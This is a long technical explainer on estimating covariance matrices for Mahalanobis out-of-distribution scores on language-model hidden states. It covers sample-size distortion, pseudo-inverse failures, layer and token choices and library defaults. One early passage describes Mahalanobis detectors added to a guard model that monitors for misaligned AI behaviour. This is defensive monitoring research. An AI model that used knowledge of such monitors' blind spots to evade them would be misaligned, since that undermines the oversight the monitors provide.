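# Estimating the covariance for Mahalanobis scores on language model hidden states

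## What a Mahalanobis score measures and why it needs a covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a group of points, with each direction scaled by how much the group varies along it. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, while working on how to compare skulls by their measurements. Engineers now use it on language models to recognise prompts unlike those they prepared the system for. They run a few hundred or a few thousand familiar prompts through the model, record the activations, and measure how far a new prompt's activations lie from the recorded ones. The scaling comes from a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every activation and the covariance of every pair. A language model has thousands of activations at each layer, so the matrix is very large, and estimating it from so few prompts is the hard part of building the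 detector.

The score is used to decide when a system should decline a prompt or hand it over. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, describe how chatbots usually do this. The chatbot scores every utterance and, if the score reaches a fixed threshold, asks a clarifying question or replies "I don't know".

Telling the model to abstain is an unreliable substitute for a distance score. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested a prompt that told code-writing models to answer only when more than 95% confident and let them say "I don't know" without penalty. The models still tended to write programs, including wrong ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 frontier models on 263 paired tasks about when to act and when to hold back, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored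 59.5%. A distance score can also supplement other safeguards. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) started with a guard model, a classifier that screens for misaligned behaviour, and added a Mahalanobis detector and a second detector based on how improbable the text is. These additions raised the share of misaligned cases caught by an average of 7 percentage points.

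### Hidden states, familiar prompts and unfamiliar ones

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of activations for each token, called the hidden state. This vector has d dimensions, where d is 4096 in Llama-3-8B (*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026). A detector needs one vector per prompt, so its builder either takes the hidden state of a single token, often the last, or averages the hidden states of all tokens.

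In-distribution (ID) prompts come from the same source as the n prompts that the builder used to fit the detector, and out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts come from a different source. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines OOD as different from the deployment reference, whether or not similar text appeared in the model's pretraining data. For example, a question about tax law is OOD for a hotel-booking assistant even if the model's pretraining data includes a lot of text about tax.

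Near-OOD prompts share the domain of the ID prompts but not their classes or intents, while far-OOD prompts come from another domain. Near-OOD prompts are much harder to detect. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that can send text messages but cannot read them. The paper's detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the same gap for a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. A Mahalanobis score on the model's input separated BBC articles from Reddit stories and casual dialogues with an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.995, but its AUROC was only 0.651 and 0.799 on two datasets of news from other publishers.

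AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD prompt scores as more unusual than a random ID prompt, with ties counting one half. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means ID prompts tend to score as more unusual than OOD prompts. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, taking the square root of every score or adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged.

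It also doesn't indicate where to put the threshold. For that, researchers usually report the false positive rate (FPR), the share of ID prompts that the detector wrongly flags at a given threshold. They often set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD prompts. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) describe this FPR as the fraction of safe prompts a system flags by mistake when it must catch 95% of harmful ones. Other papers treat ID as the positive class, so their false positives are OOD prompts that the detector missed. The two conventions can give quite different numbers for the same detector. For a baseline built on an older type of network, Podolskiy and colleagues report an FPR of 31.2% with OOD as the positive class and 50.7% with ID.

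### The score and its geometry

Write x for the hidden state of a new prompt and μ for the mean of the n fitting hidden states. The covariance matrix Σ has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and the entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations of dimensions i and j from their means. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, is the precision matrix. The squared Mahalanobis score is

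(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If the covariance matrix Σ were the identity, the Mahalanobis score would equal the squared Euclidean distance from the mean, so any difference between the two comes from Σ.

Suppose two dimensions each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so the fitting points form a narrow ellipse along the rising diagonal. Σ then has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), all divided by 0.19. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie √2 from the mean, but the first scores 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, and the second scores 3.8/0.19, which is 20. Each coordinate of the second point is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the two dimensions rarely lie that far from their means in opposite directions. A score that ignored the correlation would give both points a score of 2.

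The eigenvectors of Σ show where the difference comes from. They are perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_d along which the fitting data vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ. If yᵢ is the component of x − μ along uᵢ, the score becomes

y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d.

In the example, the eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. Each point sits on one diagonal, so the scores are 2/1.9 and 2/0.1, the same as before. The Mahalanobis distance is thus the Euclidean distance after whitening, which divides the component along each eigenvector by its standard deviation √λᵢ. The score weights each squared component by 1/λᵢ, so a direction with a hundredth of another's variance gets a hundred times its weight.

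Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested how much the low-variance directions contribute. They took an image classifier with 512 dimensions in its final features and tried to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs, its training domain, from pictures of house numbers. A score using only the nine highest-variance directions, which held about 70% of the variance, reached an AUROC of 88.09%. The other 503 directions alone reached 94.05%, slightly above the 93.92% of the full score, while plain Euclidean distance reached 89.33%. The same 503 directions were of little use for classification, supporting only 20.5% accuracy compared with 94.1% for the top nine.

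The evidence for text is similar but patchier. Podolskiy and colleagues plotted the separate terms of the sum for RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned to recognise intents, and found that OOD utterances stood out in the later, low-variance terms. RoBERTa did not show this without fine-tuning. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* likewise reports that the most telling anomalies lie in low-variance dimensions of the change in hidden state from one layer to the next. But Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that, among many vision models, some needed only a few high-variance directions for good detection, while others needed most of the spectrum.

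Using the covariance can improve detection substantially when the variance differs a lot between directions. On a text-embedding model's vectors for 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for Euclidean distance.

### How large a normal score is

If the ID hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and the builder knows Σ exactly, each yᵢ/√λᵢ is an independent standard normal variable. The score is the sum of the squares of these d variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). At d = 4096, the mean is 4096 and the standard deviation is about 90.5, so nearly all familiar prompts would score within a few per cent of one another, and none would score near zero.

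The score can therefore miss a prompt that is unusual in only one direction. If a prompt lies five standard deviations out in one direction and is ordinary in every other, that direction adds 25 to the score instead of the usual 1 or so, a small change against the score's natural spread of 90. To stand out, a prompt has to be extremely unusual in a few directions or mildly unusual in a great many.

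Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian. The mean of d still holds for any distribution with covariance Σ, but the standard deviation of √(2d) may not, and the standard deviation determines how many false alarms a threshold produces. Ganguly and colleagues report that the Euclidean distances of 10,000 safe texts from their mean, in 1,024 dimensions, closely follow the corresponding theoretical curve. If the curve held exactly, the variance would be about equal in all directions, and Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance would rank texts almost identically, which is hard to reconcile with their own comparison of the two distances.

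Saghir splits the average score of any group of prompts into two terms, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the group's centre from μ and the group's spread around that centre. For ID prompts the first term is zero and the second is d. An OOD group can have a distant centre and still average less than d if its members cluster tightly. On a hate-speech dataset, with nine features drawn from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, so the features carried information about the difference between ID and OOD prompts. The Mahalanobis score on the same features had an AUROC of 0.444, which is worse than chance. The reversal appeared only on particular tasks. Of ten earlier evaluations that Saghir rechecked, five were above chance and five were inconclusive. Better covariance estimation would not obviously fix the reversal, because the problem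 is what the score measures.

### One Gaussian or one mean per class

So far there has been one mean for all familiar prompts. The version that made the method popular uses several. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked with image classifiers and computed a separate mean μ_c for each class c. They then subtracted from every training example the mean of its own class and computed a single covariance from all the remainders together. This is the tied covariance. A new input gets its distance to the closest class:

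min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

Their justification is that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give the same formula for class probabilities as a softmax layer, the standard last step of a neural classifier, so a trained classifier's features might follow such Gaussians. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider this assumption implausible and attribute the method's success to the low-variance directions instead.

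With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 93.92% from the basic Mahalanobis score, compared with 89.88% from the classifier's own confidence. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the basic score detected only 54.5% of the unfamiliar ones. To reach the much-cited AUROC of 99.14%, they also perturbed each input slightly and took a weighted combination of scores from several layers, with settings tuned on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images.

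The same method applies directly to language models when the prompts have labels. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses it on a guardrail model with two classes, safe and unsafe, and flags any prompt that is far from both. Tying the covariance across classes helps when each class has few examples. CLINC150, a standard set of assistant requests, has 150 intents and about 15,000 training utterances, so a separate matrix for each intent would be estimated from about 100 examples.

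When prompts have no labels, we use the global version of the score, with one mean and one covariance for all of them. Ren and colleagues used it because summarisation and translation have no classes to fit. The drawback is that a single Gaussian has only one peak. If familiar prompts form two separate clusters, the overall mean falls in the empty space between them, and a prompt whose hidden state is at that mean scores zero even though it resembles nothing in the fitting set. *Rainproof* (2022) reports clusters of this kind in the hidden states of translation models and identifies them as the main weakness of the Mahalanobis score for text generation.

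Ignoring class information reduces accuracy by varying amounts, and sometimes not at all. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same AUROC, 93.92%, with and without it. Podolskiy and colleagues saw little difference on intent data, and the global version's performance fell less as they reduced the number of fitting examples. Algebra helps explain the matching AUROCs. The global covariance equals the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means, and ten class means can differ along at most nine directions. The two versions therefore differ in only a few directions, usually high-variance ones, which the score gives little weight.

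Both versions need one d × d covariance matrix. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 295,296 for the 768 dimensions of RoBERTa's base model and about 8.4 million for d = 4096. At d = 4096, a thousand prompts provide about 4.1 million numbers, roughly half as many as there are entries to estimate, and the sample covariance has no inverse with 4,096 prompts or fewer.

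## How too few prompts distort the score

The distortion from a small fitting set depends mostly on γ = d/n, the ratio of the hidden-state dimension to the number of prompts. With d prompts or fewer, the sample covariance has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, discards most of the directions in which an unfamiliar prompt could stand out. With more than d prompts, the inverse exists, but sampling noise makes it weight directions very unevenly, and this effect fades only once n is several times d.

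### With no more prompts than dimensions

The sample covariance is computed from the deviations of the n fitting hidden states from their mean. These deviations sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. This limits the rank of the covariance matrix, the number of independent directions with non-zero variance, to n − 1. With a thousand prompts in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 independent directions have zero variance, and the Mahalanobis score would have to divide by zero in each of them.

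With n prompts in C classes, the tied covariance has rank at most n − C, because estimating each class mean uses up one degree of freedom. This hardly matters for CLINC150, which has far more utterances than intents. With one prompt per class, each prompt is its own class mean, so every deviation is zero and the covariance matrix is zero too. Detectors fitted that way on LLaMA models perform at chance level.

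The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives every other direction a weight of zero. For example, with two fitting prompts at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the sample variance is 2 along the first axis and 0 along the second, so a point's score is half the square of its first coordinate. A new prompt at (3, 0) scores 4.5, while one at (0, 100) scores 0, the least anomalous score possible, although it is far from both fitting prompts. In 4,096 dimensions, the score likewise ignores any part of a deviation that lies outside the span of the fitting deviations. If an OOD deviation has no preferred direction, the span from a thousand fitting prompts contains on average only 24% of its squared length.

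Both fitting prompts in this example score exactly 1/2. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that this always happens: when d is at least n − 1 and the fitting set has no redundancies such as duplicate prompts, so that the deviations span all n − 1 possible directions, every fitting prompt scores (n − 1)²/n. To see why, stack the deviations as the rows of a matrix X. The sample covariance is XᵀX/(n − 1), so the fitting scores are the diagonal entries of

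(n − 1) · X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The part after the dot is the projection onto the space that the columns of X span. Every column sums to zero and X has rank n − 1, so this space consists of all lists of n numbers that sum to zero, whatever the prompts were. Projecting onto it just subtracts the average. Its diagonal entries are all 1 − 1/n, and multiplying by n − 1 gives (n − 1)²/n.

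With a thousand prompts, each fitting prompt scores 998.001, including any that were mislabelled or added by accident. Pires and Branco show that the distances between pairs are also all equal, so the whitened data form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Neither the scores nor the distances can therefore be used to find outliers or clusters in the fitting set. With d + 1 prompts the matrix becomes invertible, but the scores are still equal. At n = 4,097, every fitting prompt scores 4,095.

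### With more prompts than dimensions

Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so that every eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues still differ from 1, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes by how much. If n and d both grow while γ stays fixed below 1, the sample eigenvalues spread over the interval from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)², with density

√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx),

as Pan and Zhou (2008), in *Central limit theorem for Hotelling's T^2 statistic under large dimension*, state it. At d = 4096 and n = 10,000, γ is 0.41 and the interval runs from 0.13 to 2.69. The score divides by these eigenvalues, so sampling noise alone can make one direction count about 21 times as much as another when all should count the same.

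Avoiding this distortion takes a surprisingly small γ. *Effect of High Dimension* (Bai and Saranadasa, 1996) calculates that the largest sample eigenvalue is about 3,039 times the smallest at γ = 0.93, and still 3.7 times the smallest at γ = 0.1, where there are ten observations per dimension.

Small eigenvalues raise the score by more than large ones lower it. The average of 1/λ over the Marchenko–Pastur law is 1/(1 − γ), so new ID prompts score too high by about that factor. For Gaussian data there is an exact result, which engineers use in factory quality control to judge whether a new product differs from earlier ones. From the control limits in *Multivariate Control Charts* (2020), the score of a new ID prompt follows a rescaled F distribution, and its mean is

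d(n − 1)(1 + 1/n) / (n − d − 2).

At d = 4096, this mean is about 22,700 with 5,000 prompts, 6,940 with 10,000 and 4,460 with 50,000. It would be 4,096 with the true Σ.

The inflation does not show up in the fitting prompts' scores. Their average is (n − 1)d/n for any data, which is 4,095 at n = 5,000, almost exactly the expected value of d. Pires and Branco's value of (n − 1)²/n is also an upper limit on every fitting score when n is larger than d. With 5,000 prompts that limit is 4,998, while new prompts from the same source average 22,700. For Gaussian data, the fitting scores also vary less than they should. Williams, Woodall and colleagues give their exact distribution, a rescaled beta, in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic Based on the Successive Differences*. Holgersson and Dai (2014), in *High-dimensional CLTs for individual Mahalanobis distances*, derive limiting variances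 of about 2d(1 − γ) for a fitting prompt and 2d/(1 − γ)³ for a new one.

A threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitting scores is meant to flag 5% of familiar prompts. By these formulas, it would flag practically all of them at n = 5,000 and about 98% at n = 50,000. Using the fitting prompts as the ID test prompts also inflates AUROC, because even a useless detector can then separate them from OOD prompts almost perfectly.

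### Why uneven weights reduce accuracy

The harm comes from the uneven weights. Inflation by itself doesn't change AUROC, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and a threshold set on fresh prompts would account for it.

Let Δ be the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means of ID and OOD prompts that have the same covariance, Σ. If Σ is known, the average score is Δ higher for OOD prompts than for ID prompts, and the standard deviation of an ID score is √(2d), so the signal-to-noise ratio is Δ/√(2d).

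Now replace Σ by the sample covariance, and whiten with the true Σ so that all true variances are 1. For Gaussian data the sample eigenvectors point in random directions, so the shift falls on all of them about equally. It raises the score by Δ times the average of 1/λ, which is Δ/(1 − γ). The variance of an ID score is 2d times the average of 1/λ². Pan and Zhou give that average as 1/(1 − γ)³, so the noise is √(2d)/(1 − γ)^(3/2). Dividing signal by noise gives

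Δ/√(2d) × √(1 − γ).

The last factor appears because a few directions with very large weights add more to the noise than to the signal. If all the weights had been equal to 1/(1 − γ), signal and noise would have grown in proportion and the factor would be missing.

For example, a Δ of 128 could come from a shift of 11.3 standard deviations in one direction, or of 0.18 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions.

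| Fitting prompts | γ | Range of sample eigenvalues | Mean score of a new ID prompt | √(1 − γ) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ known | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.51 to 1.65 | 4,460 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.13 to 2.69 | 6,940 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.009 to 3.63 | 22,700 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Keeping 90% of the signal-to-noise ratio takes about 5.3 prompts per dimension, or 21,600 prompts here. Few builders have that many, but the loss matters mainly for near-OOD prompts. A shift with Δ = 1,000 would still give an AUROC above 0.99 with 5,000 prompts.

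Bai and Saranadasa found the same factor, √(1 − γ), in the power of Hotelling's test, which uses a Mahalanobis distance to decide whether two groups have different means. Two alternative tests use plain squared distances, with no inverse covariance, and their power does not contain this factor. In simulations, both were more powerful than Hotelling's test when γ was close to 1 and the true covariance was reasonably regular.

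Their comparison suggests a break-even point for the detector. Scaling by an estimated covariance beats plain Euclidean distance only if scaling by the true covariance would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of more than 1/√(1 − γ). This factor is about 1.04 at n = 50,000 and about 2.4 at n = 5,000. A 2.4-fold improvement is a lot to require, though hidden states with very unequal variances may well allow it.

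### Where real hidden states depart from the assumptions

Assuming equal true variances does not limit the result when n exceeds d. An invertible linear transformation of all the hidden states leaves every Mahalanobis score unchanged, so the inflation and the loss depend on d and n but not on Σ. They are therefore no smaller when the data nearly lie in a space of much lower dimension. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* describes a very favourable case in which one classification rule needs only five training vectors per class in 100 dimensions. The error of the Fisher discriminant, a classifier that inverts the covariance matrix, still depends on the full number of dimensions.

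The Gaussian assumption matters more, but not for the eigenvalues. Pan and Zhou's limits only require data that are a linear mixture of independent variables with finite fourth moments. In their simulations of Hotelling's statistic, the normal approximation already worked at d = 100 and n = 200, including for exponential and Poisson data.

Hidden states whose overall length varies from prompt to prompt do not fit that description. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) covers a wider family, in which each observation is a random direction, stretched by a fixed matrix and multiplied by a random radius. The radius scales all dimensions at once, so they are no longer independent even after whitening. If Σ is known, the Mahalanobis score is the squared radius times a constant. If the radius varies by 10%, the score varies by about 20%, which is 820 at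 d = 4096 instead of 90. The shift in the example would then give an AUROC of about 0.54 even with a perfect covariance matrix, and fitting on more prompts would not help. If the radius has heavy enough tails, the covariance is unstable or does not exist.

The formulas also require the prompts to be independent. Ten thousand prompts written from a few hundred templates carry less information about the covariance than ten thousand independent ones, so the effective γ is higher than d/n.

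OOD prompts usually differ from ID prompts in their correlations as well as their mean, and a Mahalanobis score can pick up both differences. This can make them easier to detect than the √(1 − γ) loss implies, so the loss is best read as a guide to subtle shifts in the mean, where the detector has the least signal.

### Why the worst sample size is close to d

A detector that uses a pseudo-inverse can get worse as prompts are added before it gets better. Pattern-recognition researchers call this peaking, because the error rate peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of dimensions.

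Researchers encountered this effect in the pseudo-Fisher classifier, a Fisher discriminant that uses the pseudo-inverse. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the first experiments to 1989 and connects them to the "double descent" that later researchers described in neural networks, where error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. It credits the original analysis of the pseudo-Fisher case to Raudys and Duin's *Expected classification error of the Fisher linear classifier with pseudo-inverse covariance matrix* (1998).

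Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, set out that analysis and correct one of its terms. Below n = d, each new example adds a direction to the span, so the classifier can use more of the data. But the new direction tends to have a small eigenvalue that is hard to estimate, and inverting it produces a large, unreliable weight. To test this, they added two examples at a time but kept the rank fixed by using only the leading eigenvectors. The error then tended to fall, which suggests that the growth in rank causes the rise in error. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, also warn that errors in the small eigenvalues "become immense" under the pseudo-inverse when n is close to d.

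When n is greater than d, Krijthe and Loog give a covariance term of 1 + d/(n − d), which equals 1/(1 − γ). The square root of this term divides the separation between the classes, so the classifier loses the same factor of √(1 − γ) as the detector.

The Marchenko–Pastur calculation also covers a pseudo-inverse detector with n below d, but in this case only when the true variances are equal. The detector uses only a fraction r = n/d of the directions, which multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √r, and its uneven weights multiply the ratio by √(1 − r). The combined factor, √(r(1 − r)), is largest at r = 1/2 and falls to zero at r = 1. For the example with Δ = 128, AUROC would be about 0.66 with 1,000 prompts, 0.69 with 2,048 and 0.56 with 4,000. With 5,000 prompts it would be 0.66 again, the same as with 1,000, and it would not exceed 0.69 until about 5,500.

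In the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), Loog and colleagues say that regularisation avoids the peak, and that adding purely random features can also improve the pseudo-Fisher classifier when n equals d. This makes sense if the problem is the ratio of n to d, since extra features move it away from 1.

### Simulations and tests on image models

*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) examines how far an input must lie from the familiar data before a detector can recognise it as unfamiliar. The paper works with image models, so its results apply to language models only as far as the statistics are the same. It uses 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 fitting points to resemble one class of CIFAR-10 in the features of ResNet-101, an image classifier.

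On simulated Gaussian data with 5,000 fitting points, they concluded that the detector would miss OOD points unless their measured distance (unsquared) exceeded 62. With 20,000 fitting points, the limit fell to 50. The inflation formula accounts for both limits. With 5,000 points, new familiar points lie at a distance of about 58, give or take 1.2, so almost none exceed 62. But the same inflation also increases the distances of OOD points, so the drop from 62 to 50 overstates the benefit of more data. An average OOD point passes the limit when the true shift between the means is about 17.5 with 5,000 fitting points and about 16 with 20,000.

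They also reported, too strongly, that with 5,000 fitting points the detector could not distinguish familiar points from OOD points with a true shift of 8. The √(1 − γ) formula gives an AUROC of 0.71 for this case and only 0.76 with Σ known, so the small shift explains most of the difficulty. At a shift of 32, they found that estimation error no longer mattered.

Their measurements support the formula. They divided the difference between the average distances of OOD and familiar test points by its standard error, and this statistic rose from 39 with 5,000 fitting points to 154 with 50,000. The number of test points also grew tenfold, which alone would raise the statistic to 123. The remaining increase is a factor of 1.25, close to the 1.26 that the formula predicts.

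Their Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of about 50% in 2,000 dimensions when fitted on two classes of 1,000 points each. A score based on local density, which needs no covariance matrix, stayed above 80%. The total number of fitting points equals the number of dimensions here, which is the worst possible sample size, so the result does not show how the detector performs with small samples in general. With 10,000 points per class, the detector came much closer to the density-based score.

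On real image features, the gap between fitting and test images was far larger with a separate covariance for each CIFAR-10 class (a statistic of 40 on average) than with a tied covariance (9), as the theory predicts. Yet with CIFAR-100 images as OOD, the separate matrices reached an AUROC of 85.9%, while the tied matrix reached only 78.2% despite being estimated from ten times the data. Euclidean distance reached 87.4%. On a second model, DenseNet-169, each class had 500 images for 1,664 dimensions, so the separate matrices were singular. They still did about as well as the tied matrix on house numbers (81.3% and 81.8%), where Euclidean distance did worst, at 75.2%. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that no version was best everywhere. Sampling noise is evidently only one influence on accuracy, and on these features the fit of the Gaussian model probably mattered at least as much.

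### What common software does with a singular matrix

Fortuna, an open-source library, computes a tied covariance and always applies a pseudo-inverse. A comment in its code calls this "a reasonable approach" and notes that a matrix can be invertible in double precision but singular in single precision. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to directions in which the fitting prompts do not vary, and a user with fewer prompts than dimensions gets the failures described above without warning.

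The detector in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* sums the squared deviations without dividing by n, adds 0.000001 to each diagonal entry, and then takes an ordinary inverse. With a thousand prompts, a direction with a variance of 1 gets a weight of about 0.001, and a direction in which the prompts do not vary gets a weight of a million. The score then depends almost entirely on the part of the hidden state outside the span of the fitting prompts, which is the part that Fortuna discards.

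In the equal-variance example with 1,000 prompts and Δ = 128, the pseudo-inverse gives an AUROC of about 0.66, while the tiny addition gives about 0.80 in exact arithmetic because it weights all the unseen directions equally. Single-precision arithmetic, the PyTorch default, may remove this advantage. Adding 0.000001 to a single-precision number of 32 or more leaves it unchanged, and the sum over a thousand prompts reaches 32 in any dimension with a variance above 0.032. The matrix then stays singular apart from rounding errors, and those errors determine the inverse.

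Neither library checks whether n exceeds d. A builder can check by computing the covariance in double precision and counting the eigenvalues clearly above zero. If there are fewer than d, the library's default determines how the missing directions affect the score.

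## Choosing and preparing the hidden states

Before estimating a covariance, the builder has to choose which layer to use, which token or tokens represent a prompt, and whether to rescale the vectors. These choices set d, n and the variance in each direction, so they determine how hard the estimation is.

The hidden-state dimension, d, depends on the model, and developers publish it in the model's configuration file, usually as "hidden_size". It is 2,880 for gpt-oss-20b, 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B, 4,096 for Qwen3-8B and 5,376 for Gemma 3 27B. Keeping 90% of the signal-to-noise ratio would take about 5.3 prompts per dimension, or roughly 15,200 prompts for gpt-oss-20b and 28,300 for Gemma 3 27B.

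### Which layer and which token

The simplest choice is the hidden state of the last token. Most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole prompt. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) chose it partly for this reason in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. The main alternative is to average hidden states across tokens. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests doing this with the last layer's hidden states, over all the tokens a model generates.

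Averaging hidden states over a prompt's tokens makes their variance depend on the prompt's length. Suppose each token's hidden state is the sum of a part shared by the whole prompt and an independent part specific to the token. Averaging over m tokens leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the token-specific part by m. The token-specific variance is then ten times larger for a 10-token prompt than for a 100-token prompt, and one covariance matrix cannot fit both. Short ID prompts will tend to score too high and long ones too low. Plotting the scores of ID prompts against their length would show whether this happens.

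Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) compared layers and pooling methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They wanted to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar prompts, so their results may not carry over fully to OOD detection. On eleven datasets, they ranked the model's answers by Mahalanobis score, rejected the most unusual ones first and tracked the average quality of the rest. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is 0 for a random rejection order and 1 for a perfect one.

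With one averaged vector per answer, PRR was close to zero or negative in most cases. The score was informative only on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and even there it did not beat the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Scoring each token and averaging the scores worked better on every dataset except SamSum, where the methods were about equal. Averaged vectors usually did best at the last layer, while token-level scores did best at middle layers in all but two cases, so it makes sense to compare layers and pooling methods together.

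The comparison also changes the sample size. Seven of the eleven datasets had at most 2,000 training texts, fewer than the dimensions of either model, so a covariance fitted to one vector per text had no inverse. The other four had 5,000, which gives a γ of 0.82 on Llama. Token-level fitting used many more vectors on most datasets, because answers could run to 128 or 256 tokens. Part of its advantage may come from a less noisy covariance matrix.

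Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the token-level detector only to tokens from answers that were correct or scored well enough on an automatic quality measure. This raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA compared with using all answers. For a prompt detector, the equivalent would be to remove mislabelled or irrelevant prompts before fitting.

### Combining several layers

Someone who cannot choose one layer can use several. Concatenating four layers of 4,096 dimensions raises d to 16,384, which gives the covariance matrix 16 times as many entries as it has for one layer. In *X-Mahalanobis*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead take a weighted sum of a pretrained transformer's layers, using calculated importance weights, and compute one Mahalanobis distance on the result. This leaves d unchanged. They report better detection than existing methods, both with and without fine-tuning.

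Vazhentsev and colleagues combine scores instead of vectors. They compute a token-level score at every layer, reduce these scores to 10 principal components and train a linear regression to predict answer quality. The best version for long answers uses relative distances, which subtract a second distance computed on background text, and adds the model's answer probability as a feature. On Llama, this version raised PRR on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 0.405 for the probability alone to 0.816. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, PRR rose only from 0.687 to 0.702, and without the probability feature it fell to 0.394.

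The regression also needs answers with quality labels, which a builder with only familiar prompts does not have. The regression transferred unevenly to new tasks. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the other datasets, PRR fell from 0.816 to 0.681 on MMLU and from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA.

### Why many tokens are not many samples

Hidden states from the same prompt are correlated because the tokens share a topic and a style, and attention copies information between them. Three hundred prompts of 200 tokens each therefore provide 60,000 hidden states but far fewer independent samples, which may be too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions.

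The cost of this dependence is easy to calculate for Gaussian data. If any two tokens of the same prompt have correlation ρ along some direction, the estimated variance in that direction is as noisy as an estimate from

60,000 / (1 + 199ρ²)

independent tokens. This is about 20,000 for a correlation of 0.1, 1,180 for 0.5 and 370 for 0.9. At a correlation of 1, it is 300, the number of prompts.

Checking the rank of the matrix will not reveal the problem. Variation within prompts can fill all 4,096 dimensions and make the matrix invertible, but the differences between the 300 prompt averages span at most 299 dimensions. In the remaining directions, the matrix contains only the variation within prompts. A new prompt of a familiar kind, on a slightly different topic, can then score as unusual just because it is new.

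Vazhentsev and colleagues pool all the selected tokens without correcting for dependence among them. When they train the regression, though, they split the training data by prompt, fitting the covariance on one part and computing the regression's inputs on the other. A prompt detector needs the same kind of split, because splitting tokens at random puts the same prompts in both the fitting and test sets, and false alarms on new prompts then don't show up in testing.

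They also found that 200 to 500 training texts gave results only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000 on most datasets. These results came from the regression, which could rely on the answer probability when the distances were noisy, so they are weaker evidence that a few hundred texts are enough to estimate the covariance.

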